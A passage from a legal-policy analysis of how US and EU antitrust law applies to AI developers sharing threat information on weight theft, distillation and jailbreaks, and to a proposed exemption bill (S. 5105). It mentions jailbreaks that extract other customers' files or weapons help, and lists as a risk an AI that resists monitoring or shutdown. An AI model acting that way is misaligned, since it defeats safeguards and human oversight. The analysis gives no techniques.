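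Companies must protect the indicators they receive, remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, and obey lawful restrictions that the sender sets. The last requirement supports the Forum's list of permitted uses. The Act also leaves contracts and trade secrets intact, so A could still sue C for using a shared jailbreak in a sales pitch.

### What the exemption leaves out

The U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* lists conduct the Act does not permit: price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotting, and exchanging price or cost information, customer lists, or information about future competitive planning. In the earlier example, where an attacker reached servers reserved for a product launch, the exemption covers the attacker's network address, but the launch date is future competitive planning. A's lawyers should remove the date, which C doesn't need.

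The mention of boycotts matters if A and B withhold their threat feed from C until it passes an audit. The Act gives C no right to receive what A and B send each other, but it also doesn't protect a joint refusal to share it. A court would apply ordinary antitrust law, and the result would depend largely on how much C needs the feed.

The bar on lawsuits stops people from suing C for sending a warning, but C would still fear creating evidence, because customers could sue it for weak security and try to use the warning against it.

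The Act gives federal agencies no authority to withhold their indicators from a company because the company contributes none. A private center can set such a rule to deter free riders, but a federally run AI-ISAC would need authority from another statute.

### Theft of weights, distillation and jailbreaks

Whether the exemption covers a warning about an AI model depends mostly on two terms in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify, for example, a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an incident caused. Congress wrote these definitions with conventional computer attacks in mind,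 and no court appears to have applied them to an AI model.

**Theft of weights** fits the definition easily, because the weights are information stored on a computer system and copying them without permission destroys their confidentiality. A can tell C which address the thief used, which flaw let the thief in and what the thief took, since the definition includes a description of the stolen information. It probably doesn't cover a spy who persuades an engineer to explain a training method over dinner, because that theft doesn't happen on or through an information system.

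**Distillation through paid accounts** is harder, because the distiller uses a service that the developer sells. The definition in the U.S. Code excludes actions that do nothing more than break a consumer service's terms or license. Three cases show where the exemption might start to apply:

| What the distiller does | Is it a cybersecurity threat? |
|---|---|
| Pays under its real name and trains a rival model on the answers | Probably not |
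| Opens thousands of accounts under false names and replaces those the developer bans | Arguable |
| Tricks the service into revealing encrypted reasoning | Probably |

A company that pays under its real name has broken its contract but received only the answers it paid for. A developer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because a business contract isn't a "consumer" agreement. The developer would still have to show an unauthorized effort to harm the confidentiality or security of its system.

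The developer's argument is stronger when the distiller uses false names, because the distiller has then defeated controls meant to keep it out, as well as broken the terms of service. But a court could decide that those controls protect the developer's business and not its computers. The developer's case is clearest for the encrypted reasoning, since it specifically tried to keep that information secret.

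Even if the exemption covers distillation, a list of banned accounts might count as a customer list. A could argue that people who use false identities aren't genuine customers, but those people did pay. It would be safer for A to send C the network addresses and a description of the pattern, without the account holders' names or spending.

CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) argues that uncertainty about which AI-specific problems the Act covers discourages companies from sharing information. It notes that the Department of Homeland Security updated its guidance on the Act in November 2025 without mentioning AI. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly authorize sharing indicators of distillation, including unusual query patterns and coordinated extraction. This would settle the main uncertainty if Congress also explained how the ban on exchanging customer lists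 applies to fraudulent accounts.

The exemption clearly covers only some jailbreaks. The Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. If a jailbreak makes C's model reveal another customer's files, it defeats a security control, and the exemption lets A warn C about it. If a jailbreak makes the model explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it defeats a filter that protects the public, while C's computers keep working normally. C could argue that this jailbreak harms the system's integrity by making it behave in a way C prohibited, but that reads "integrity" more broadly than usual.

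A jailbreak that produces malware falls between these examples. It may not threaten C's own system, but it could be part of an attack on a hospital's, and the Act covers threats to anyone's system. The exemption is therefore more likely to cover the jailbreaks in the Forum's new rating method for cyber threats than those that help with biological weapons.

The Forum's agreement covers more than the exemption does. Most of what the agreement calls threats should qualify for the exemption, as should some vulnerabilities. Most of its third category, capabilities of concern, would not, because a model's ability to help design a biological weapon, for example, is neither an attack on a computer nor a flaw in one. Sharing information outside the exemption isn't automatically illegal, but the companies have to defend it under the ordinary antitrust rules.

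### An exemption that keeps expiring

Congress passed the Act for a ten-year term and has since renewed it only for short periods. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) and Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* give the dates through early 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) covers the latest extension.

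| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 | The Act took effect |
| September 30, 2025 | It expired during a budget dispute |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | Congress renewed it through September 30, 2026 |
| Late September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill extended it through December 11, 2026 |

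If the Act lapses again, exchanges that took place before the lapse keep their protection. A warning that A sends on December 10 would stay exempt, but the same warning sent on December 14 might not be, unless Congress backdated the next renewal. Companies can manage this uncertainty for a single message, but it is harder to build a monitoring center that takes two years to set up when the law it depends on expires in a few weeks.

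The House's annual defense bill includes a longer renewal. Section 1706 would extend the Act through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the procedures for federal sharing, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Adding a definition of AI would not by itself make distillation a cybersecurity threat. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the House passed the bill 216 to 212 on July 22.

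The Senate's bill has no such renewal, and debate on it had not begun by early November. Starks (2026) explains in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has objected to a long extension. He wants it tied to limits on the agency CISA, whose past work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. The Trump administration supports a straightforward extension, as do the 35 business groups that wrote to Congress on November 1.

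As of early December, Congress does not appear to have renewed the Act beyond December 11. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that lawmakers had not agreed on spending levels and that the White House had already sent them requests for another stopgap bill. Earlier extensions were part of such bills, so another short extension seems more likely this month than a ten-year renewal. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, which will change the committee leadership and could end Paul's ability to block a longer extension.

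An anonymous congressional staffer quoted by CNAS predicted that the Act's expiry could cut flows of threat information by 80% to 90%. The Act has since lapsed twice, once for about six weeks, but CNAS doesn't report how much sharing changed. Without the Act, the antitrust risk of sending C a hostile network address would still be very low. Losing the protection from other lawsuits would probably matter more to companies, and a cautious lawyer might tell A to wait until Congress acted.

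### Joint research under the 1984 act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives weaker protection to a wider range of projects. Congress passed it for joint research in 1984 and added joint production in 1993. It requires courts to judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, even if the arrangement resembles one that is illegal per se.

The law can also reduce what members pay if they lose an antitrust suit. To qualify, they must tell the Justice Department and the FTC who they are and what the venture will do within 90 days of signing their agreement, and the government publishes a notice. A successful plaintiff can then recover only actual losses, plus interest and legal costs. If the $100 million overcharge in the earlier example came from a notified venture, A, B and C would owe about $100 million in damages instead of $300 million. They could still lose the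 case, and the government could still sue them.

The act would suit a project to develop a tool that blocks bulk copying of weights, or a standard test for an audit. A monitoring center might qualify as joint production of a service if its main facilities were in the United States. Routine audits are a worse fit, because inspecting C's backups every year is neither research nor clearly production. Members can't use the venture to exchange information about costs or prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. The act also generally doesn't cover restrictions on members' other research, so it wouldn't protect a pact not to train larger models.

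Standards bodies have had similar protection since 2004 if their procedures are open and balanced and include a right of appeal. The protection covers the body but not the companies that take part. The standards organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could therefore limit the damages it might owe, but the three companies could still owe triple damages for what they did there.

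### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could protect arrangements that the other statutes don't cover. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defense, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against antitrust suits and prosecutions. Unlike the 2015 exemption, Section 708 has no expiry date.

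Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wanted A, B and C to audit one another and run a joint monitoring center:

1. An official with delegated presidential authority finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. Repeated attempts by a foreign state to steal weights might be enough.
2. The department announces a meeting, invites interested parties and works out the agreement with them. A federal official chairs the meeting.
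3. The attorney general consults the FTC and must find that no less anticompetitive agreement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and that doing without one couldn't either.
4. The companies carry out the agreement while officials monitor them and keep records. It lasts up to five years, and the government can renew it.

To use the defense in court, the companies must prove that they followed the agreement and the rules. They lose it if their purpose was to violate the antitrust laws.

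The process can move fairly quickly in an emergency. In May 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting on an agreement to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment and other medical goods during the pandemic, and it put the agreement into effect that August. The government has also used Section 708 for years to arrange access to commercial ships and tankers in wartime.

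For A, B and C, Section 708 is better suited to joint operations and audits with real consequences than to everyday sharing, which needs to happen within minutes and usually has enough protection already. It could let the companies require C to fix serious flaws before receiving sensitive reports. In principle, it could even cover a joint pause in training. But the attorney general would have to conclude that nothing less restrictive would work, which would be difficult if better guards or a government contract could protect the weights instead. The companies would also need a government sponsor to start the process.

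### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, a company planning a joint project could also consult the general guidelines on collaboration among competitors that the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. Their most concrete feature was a safe harbor under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market, unless it was illegal per se or amounted to a merger.

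When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they argued that such safe harbors had no basis in antitrust statutes. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) agrees and argues that the greatest harm comes from projects that companies abandon before anyone hears of them. This harm is plausible but very hard to measure.

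In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into possible new guidelines. ICLE asked them to restore the 20% safe harbor, add a 25% one for joint research, and give successful projects that outgrow the limit two years to adjust. It also proposed a safe harbor for sharing cyber threat intelligence and favorable treatment for safety standards that are open to everyone on equal terms. The American Antitrust Institute wanted clearer rules on restrictions that support a legitimate joint project.

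Restoring the market-share limits would do little for the leading developers. Three developers with 15% of a market each would together hold 45%, more than twice the general limit. The old guidelines also had a safe harbor for research, which applied if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. That could help a small venture, but not one that included nearly every frontier developer. A safe harbor for particular kinds of information would be more useful, because sharing a hostile network address is harmless whatever the companies' market share.

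The agencies had not replaced the guidelines by July, and in September Woodward said the Justice Department was still considering guidance on AI safety. The department could use such guidance to explain how it views distillation and jailbreaks, which the 2014 statement doesn't cover.

### Private meetings with the government

In March 2025, companies also lost a protected way to meet with federal officials when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which it had run since 2006. Federal law normally requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their records. CIPAC was exempt, so power companies or banks could discuss their weaknesses with officials in private and give joint advice.

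Without it, A, B and C could each brief an agency separately, but a regular group meeting might have to follow the open-meeting rules. C would be unlikely to describe a weakness in its network in public. The 2015 Act partly solves this by keeping indicators that companies share with the government out of public records, but it doesn't create a committee where the companies can agree on advice.

CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR-CI, is meant to give companies and agencies a framework for cooperating again. It could help the government bring developers together for meetings. Like CIPAC, it doesn't exempt participants from antitrust law, because a department can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't authorized. If A, B and C talked about release dates at such a meeting, the presence of officials would not protect them.

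### The six test cases

Existing law gives the most protection to conduct that already carried the least antitrust risk. For the riskier items, the only possible defense is a Section 708 agreement, and the table assumes that the government has sponsored and approved one that specifically includes the conduct. The entries are predictions, and those for the 2015 Act apply only while it is in force.

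| What A, B and C do | 2014 statement | 2015 Act | 1984 research act | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share an attacker's network address | Yes | Yes | Usually unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Share a list of accounts banned for distillation | Unclear | Arguable for attack patterns, doubtful for customer names | Possibly, within a project to detect distillation | Possible |
| Share the date of a coming training run | No | No, it is future competitive planning | Only if a joint project reasonably needs it | Possible if security requires it |
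| Share security budgets | No | No, they are cost information | Only if a joint project reasonably needs them | Possible, but hard to justify |
| Refuse C the threat feed until it passes an audit | No | No, if it amounts to a boycott | Possibly, as a membership rule of a qualifying venture | Possible |
| Agree not to train larger models before reaching a security level | No | No | No, it restricts members' other research | Possible in principle, but very hard to justify |

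## The dispute over a new antitrust exemption

The 2015 exemption protects companies that warn one another about stolen model weights. It may not cover distillation or most jailbreaks, and it doesn't cover a joint delay. On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105), which would deal with all three. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a companion bill of the same name (H.R. 9914) that day. Congress does not appear to have passed either bill by early December.

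S. 5105 would let rivals share information and assistance about certain AI risks. It would separately let them agree to delay or limit AI systems after notifying the Justice Department. Most of the dispute is about agreements to delay.

### Which risks the bill covers

The bill lists six risks. In simplified form, they are that an AI system could:

- seriously threaten US national security in the hands of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, for example after a theft or distillation
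- give substantial help to someone making a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- make it much harder for its developer or the government to monitor it or shut it down
- improve itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- be vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

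This list fills several gaps in the 2015 Act. Under the second item, developer A could warn developers B and C that its new model can help someone design a virus, or that a jailbreak makes an existing model do so. The bill also defines unauthorized access to include systematic querying meant to copy a model's abilities, so A would not have to argue that a distiller has attacked its computers.

The bill does not cover ordinary commercial copying. If an American startup distilled A's model to sell a cheaper writing assistant, A probably could not use the exemption to help B block the startup, unless the copy created one of the listed dangers or benefited one of the four countries.

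"Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff. The sharing permission could therefore cover a security audit, a joint monitoring center or an investigator A lends to C, as well as a feed of threat indicators.

### How a company would use the exemption in court

Suppose company A sends companies B and C a list of 5,000 accounts that it has linked to a Chinese developer. One of the accounts belongs to an honest startup. B and C both ban the startup, which then sues all three for conspiring against it.

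The exemption is an affirmative defense, so the companies would have to raise it and prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes if they make up no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action, but it doesn't say how much that is. A message from A describing the distiller's methods would support the defense, while one that added "This should also stop them undercutting us" would help the startup's lawyers challenge it.

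As recipients of the information, B and C would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, B could store the list where its sales staff can't open it and record who reads it. If C gave the list to its sales team, C would lose the exemption, but A could apparently keep its own, so A would have less reason to worry about what C might do.

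Proving a purpose usually takes evidence, so a court might not be able to end the case early. The 2015 Act requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over qualifying sharing, but S. 5105 has no similar rule. S. 5105 also covers only antitrust claims, so customers who sued C for weak security could still try to use C's warnings against it.

The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that violates antitrust law. The exemption would block the injunction only if the companies proved that they had acted for security, and it would not block it if the attorney general showed that their conduct was likely to increase the covered AI risks overall. Harm to competition alone would not be enough, so if A, B and C proved their purpose and their plan reduced the risk, the attorney general could not stop it just because customers paid more.

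### Notice without approval

The bill requires companies to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division before they delay or limit AI together. The notice must describe the specific risk and the scope of the planned restriction. The department doesn't have to approve the plan, and there is no waiting period, so companies could send the notice on Monday and stop training on Tuesday. The bill also sets no limit on how long a delay may last.

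The notice would stay out of public records, and the department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Some secrecy is sensible, because a notice might describe a weakness nobody has fixed. But a customer who saw three companies postpone their models in the same week might not learn that the companies had agreed to the delay.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is much stricter, because the attorney general must approve an agreement before it takes effect. The government must also publish the agreement in ordinary cases, and the attorney general reports on its effects every year, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*.

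Approval under Section 708 may be easier to get than it sounds. Mondaq found no reports of an attorney general rejecting a proposed agreement, probably because officials help shape the proposals first. President Trump has authorized the procedure twice in his second term, for munitions and nuclear energy. Requiring approval for agreements to delay AI would take some time, but officials could narrow an agreement before it began.

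### What neither permission should shelter

Like the 2015 Act, S. 5105 lists conduct that it does not permit. Its list is shorter and limits only the permission to share.

| Conduct | 2015 Act | Sharing under S. 5105 | Delay under S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolizing, boycotting | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed |
| Exchanging price or cost information | Excluded | Excluded | Not listed |
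| Exchanging customer lists | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |
| Exchanging information about future competitive planning | Excluded | Not listed | Not listed |

The new sharing list in S. 5105 leaves out the two items that make it risky to share banned accounts or training dates under the 2015 Act. Companies could share that information under S. 5105 if they could prove a security purpose. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says the legislation "tracks" the 2015 Act but doesn't explain the omissions.

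An agreement on chatbot prices would remain illegal even without a list for delays, because it doesn't delay or limit AI. But some limits on AI can also divide up a market. Suppose companies A, B and C agree that their biology models are too dangerous for general release, and that A will offer its model only to drug companies, B only to universities and C only to hospitals. Each company has limited its model, but each also has a group of customers to itself. If the list applied to delays, its ban on dividing up a market would prohibit this agreement. Without the list, a court would have to decide whether safety was the companies' exclusive purpose.

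The sponsors' summaries obscure which restrictions apply to which parts of the bill. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts as applying to the whole bill. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, says that companies must notify the department before any coordinated action, although the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

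The bill would change the answers to several of the six test cases. The new answers are also predictions, and they assume that the companies can prove their purpose.

| What A, B and C do | Would S. 5105 exempt it? |
|---|---|
| Share an attacker's network address | Yes, if the attack involves a covered risk |
| Share a list of accounts banned for distillation | Probably, if the distiller serves one of the four countries or the copy would be dangerous |
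| Share the date of a coming training run | Possibly, if a security task requires it |
| Share security budgets | No, they are cost information |
| Refuse C the threat feed until it passes an audit | No, if it amounts to a boycott |
| Agree not to train larger models before reaching a security level | Probably, after notice |

A and B would therefore find it easier to get protection for a joint halt in training than for requiring C to pass an audit before it received their warnings. This is strange, because the halt restricts competition more. However, the three companies could combine the two ideas by agreeing not to train larger models until each had passed an audit, which would put more pressure on C than the threat of losing the warnings.

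### Amodei's waiver and *Buist v. Anthropic*

The argument became much more public in September 2026. In an essay about slowing AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations between developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Stan recounts.

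OpenAI evidently believes its current talks are lawful without an exemption. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, who said only that some conversations would need a waiver. Developers can compare ways of testing a model at little legal risk, but discussing how fast each should develop the next one is much riskier.

On September 18, four consumers used these statements in a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, in federal court in Northern California. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, in violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

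The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway. It does not allege that their safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because each company could have decided independently that slowing down was wise. Lehane's statement is probably the plaintiffs' most useful evidence, since it confirms that three of the four defendants were working together. But companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow their products. The plaintiffs would also need to show that customers lost something, for example by paying the same subscription price for a worse model.

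The case concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of threat information. Sharing a list of hostile network addresses doesn't delay anyone's next model, so even a victory for the plaintiffs would do little to settle whether one company may send such a list to another. The suit could still discourage such sharing if nervous lawyers told the companies to cut back all contact with each other.

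The court had apparently not ruled on the complaint by early December. S. 5105 probably would not help the defendants if Congress passed it now, because it has no clause covering earlier conduct. The companies also could not have sent the advance notice the bill requires for a delay.

### How antitrust officials responded

Mondaq collected the views of four current and former officials, all of whom doubted that AI companies need a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He worries that the largest companies would use both to keep out smaller competitors. Woodward, the current head of the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work.

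Two officials from the Biden administration were skeptical too. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, argued that existing laws can deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He added that AI companies can deliver safe and secure products without coordinating.

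These officials were not all responding to S. 5105. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. That request goes much further than permission to share lists of fraudulent accounts. Kanter is probably right about most exchanges of threat indicators, but his argument is less reassuring for developers that want to pause together, because a court could rule a pause illegal without considering its benefits.

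Khan's approach also addresses product safety rather than collective security. Existing law may punish C for selling a dangerous product and encourage other companies to be careful, but it doesn't help C recognize the thief who has just broken into A.

Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's second term and is now at the think tank American Compass, supports the bill. In a statement that Banks's office published, she said the exemption was "well crafted" to limit the competition risk from information sharing. She didn't mention coordinated delays in the statement.

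### The case for an exemption in four premises

The supporters' argument can be set out as follows:

1. **Benefit.** Cooperation among developers reduces serious AI risks.
2. **Deterrence.** Doubt about antitrust law prevents some of this cooperation.
3. **Guidance.** Agency guidance can't remove the doubt, because private plaintiffs can still sue.
4. **Narrowness.** A narrow exemption would remove the doubt without sheltering collusion.

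Sharing plausibly helps, though nobody has measured the benefit well. A warning does little for C if C has no one to act on it.

There is even less evidence for a joint delay, because frontier developers do not appear to have completed one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a pause by one company would achieve little because its rivals would continue. He points to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, that asked all developers to stop training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. This is good evidence that appeals fail, but it doesn't show that an agreement would succeed. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

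The evidence that antitrust law deters AI developers from working together on security comes mostly from people who want the law to change. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that legal uncertainty was limiting the exchange of information about distillation, and the Forum's director asked Congress for clarity. Schnabel and Crane support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) because it would help stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Schnabel is president of the Law Reform Institute, which has endorsed the bill. Google is the only frontier developer among the endorsers that Schiff's office lists.

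The developers' behavior suggests that legal doubt is only a partial obstacle to sharing information. Six of them share information under the Forum's agreement, and OpenAI held its talks without waiting for Congress. Developers may also withhold information because they distrust one another, which an exemption would not change. The 2015 Act has lapsed twice, but no one appears to have published a comparison of sharing before and during the lapses, so they don't settle how much legal protection matters.

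Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, gives a reason to pass it even if the companies exaggerate their fears. He says they would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if they had an exemption. If A still refused to warn C, outsiders would have better grounds to blame A's commercial interests.

Guidance has the strongest legal support of the four. Felstead adds that state attorneys general can ignore federal guidance too. In *Buist*, private plaintiffs sued over an alleged slowdown, but there appears to be no similar suit over shared threat indicators.

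To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer thinks it has a 2% chance of being sued for sharing threat information and a 50% chance of being sued over a pause. Defending either suit costs $20 million, and an exemption cuts the chance of losing to a tenth of what it was.

| | Sharing | Joint pause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a suit | 2% | 50% |
| Damages if the developer loses | $300 million | $3 billion |
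| Chance of losing without an exemption | 5% | 40% |
| Expected cost without an exemption | $0.7 million | $610 million |
| Chance of losing with an exemption | 0.5% | 4% |
| Expected cost with an exemption | $0.4 million | $70 million |

The exemption saves about $0.3 million for sharing threat indicators, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, and $540 million for a pause, the conduct that worries antitrust officials most. On these assumptions, guidance might be enough to reassure a company that wants to share indicators, while a company that wants to join a pause would need a statute.

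How narrow the exemption is depends heavily on how courts would read "exclusive purpose". Blocking a Chinese distiller also protects the developers' sales. If a court found this commercial benefit to be a substantial part of the purpose, the exemption would not apply in the case its sponsors emphasize. If courts routinely overlooked such benefits, companies could more easily cite security to justify agreements meant to protect their profits.

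A joint pause raises the same problem. A developer that delays a training run also delays spending hundreds of millions of dollars, and it worries less about losing customers if its rivals have stopped too. The companies could sincerely fear an accident and still welcome the break from competition. The burden of proof would help expose a sham, but it would not separate the two motives when both are real.

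Critics doubt that the companies' motives are so mixed. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse" and discusses how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Motive alone would not determine whether an exemption was harmful or safe. Smaller developers have a more practical reason to object. A, B and C could agree to limit new models when they already had profitable ones to sell. A small company outside the pact could keep developing models, but one that needed to join, perhaps to keep a government customer, might have to stop before it had anything to sell.

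Felstead also wants protection against this kind of abuse. He thinks Congress or the agencies should create a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, and he rejects a general exemption for AI developers. New guidelines could explain when courts should weigh a pause's benefits against its harms. He considers a binding law the cleanest solution, though the least likely to pass soon. Congress could require every frontier developer to stop when a model crosses a specified danger threshold. A, B and C would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement among themselves.

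Under a mandate, Congress rather than the largest companies would set the threshold. This would not fully answer Ferguson's objection, because a small developer might find the required tests too expensive. It also would not help A and C exchange warnings, so they would still need guidance or an exemption for that.

### Did the exemption get into the defense bill?

Supporters of other measures often try to attach them to the defense policy bill because Congress passes one almost every year. Latta tried this in June with an early version of the exemption, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22, and the sponsors introduced their separate bills the next day. This timing suggests the House had not adopted the amendment, though sponsors sometimes introduce a separate bill as a backup.

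The Senate's side is more confusing. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, although the headline says only that they sought one. Both can be true if senators got the exemption included at one stage of the negotiations. It had not passed the Senate, which had not begun debating its defense bill by early November. A vote to start debate failed 50 to 46 on July 14, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

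The exemption is therefore still a proposal. Nothing public appears to show that it is in the House-passed bill or in a compromise between the two chambers. The latest public text appears to be the one the sponsors introduced on July 23, which in several ways favors the companies more than Latta's June amendment does.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Companies may exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay | Companies may make agreements to delay |
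| Who receives notice | The attorney general and the FTC | The head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who may seek an injunction under the bill | The attorney general or the FTC | The attorney general |
| How the companies can lose protection from an injunction | Either agency determines that they acted in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive | They fail to prove their purpose, or the attorney general shows that they increased AI risks overall |

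The last change matters most. Under the June version, an agency could have acted against a sincere safety pact because it unreasonably harmed competition, but the July version removed that ground. Restoring it, or requiring approval before a delay began, would address some of the officials' concerns without weakening the permission to share.

The defense bill's future was uncertain in mid-November because the parties disagreed over military spending and Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defense spending. If the current Congress does not pass the exemption before it ends in early January, S. 5105 and H.R. 9914 will expire and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

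Whitesides and Representative Pat Harrigan, another sponsor of H.R. 9914, have also tried a less controversial approach, introducing the AI Cyber Defense Act on October 22. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Published standards could help C protect itself even without a warning from A. But C would be free to ignore them, and they would not settle whether A may send C its list of banned accounts.

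## European and British competition law

S. 5105 would change only American antitrust law. If developers A, B and C used the bill to delay their next models together, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, could still fine them for the same agreement.

EU competition law covers an agreement between companies based anywhere in the world if they carry it out in the EU, or if it has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects there. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) expect the law to cover most agreements between AI developers, because the market is global and the largest developers have European subsidiaries.

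In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a defence that American pulp producers based on a US statute exempting their export association from antitrust law. The court reasoned that the statute permitted such associations but did not require them, so the producers could have obeyed both sets of rules. The 2015 Act and S. 5105 also permit cooperation without requiring it.

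The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. Customers can also sue in national courts, though they recover only their actual losses, not three times as much.

### How Article 101 works

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing but don't reach an agreement. If one developer tells another when its next model will come out, and the second developer stays in the market, the Commission can presume that the second developer used the information unless it shows otherwise, for example by proving that it objected at once.

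A restriction **by object**, such as price-fixing, is so likely to harm competition that the Commission doesn't have to show any effect. An agreement of this kind still counts as one even if the companies had good intentions or never carried it out. A restriction **by effect** requires evidence that the agreement noticeably worsened, or probably would worsen, price, output, quality, variety or innovation compared with what would have happened without it.

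Companies can still defend a restriction under Article 101(3). Suppose A, B and C refuse to share sensitive reports with anyone who hasn't passed an expensive security audit, and this puts a small developer at a serious disadvantage. The three companies would have to prove that:

1. the audit requirement brings real benefits, such as fewer leaks
2. customers receive a fair share of those benefits
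3. a cheaper audit or a looser rule would not achieve the same thing
4. the requirement leaves enough competition in the market

This resembles the US rule of reason, but the companies bear more of the burden of proof. If the Commission establishes a restriction by object, it does not have to prove harm, which most American plaintiffs fail to do.

European law may be more open to safety arguments. In 1994 the Commission approved a joint venture to make a new type of car glass, partly because it would make driving safer. Hua and Belfield cite this decision to argue that safer AI could satisfy the first condition. They also warn that companies need convincing evidence of the benefit, which would be hard to provide for weight theft because nobody knows how many thefts to expect without the agreement.

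Article 101 doesn't apply to conduct that national law requires, if the law leaves the companies no room to compete. As in the United States, encouragement from officials doesn't exempt the conduct.

### Sharing information and setting standards

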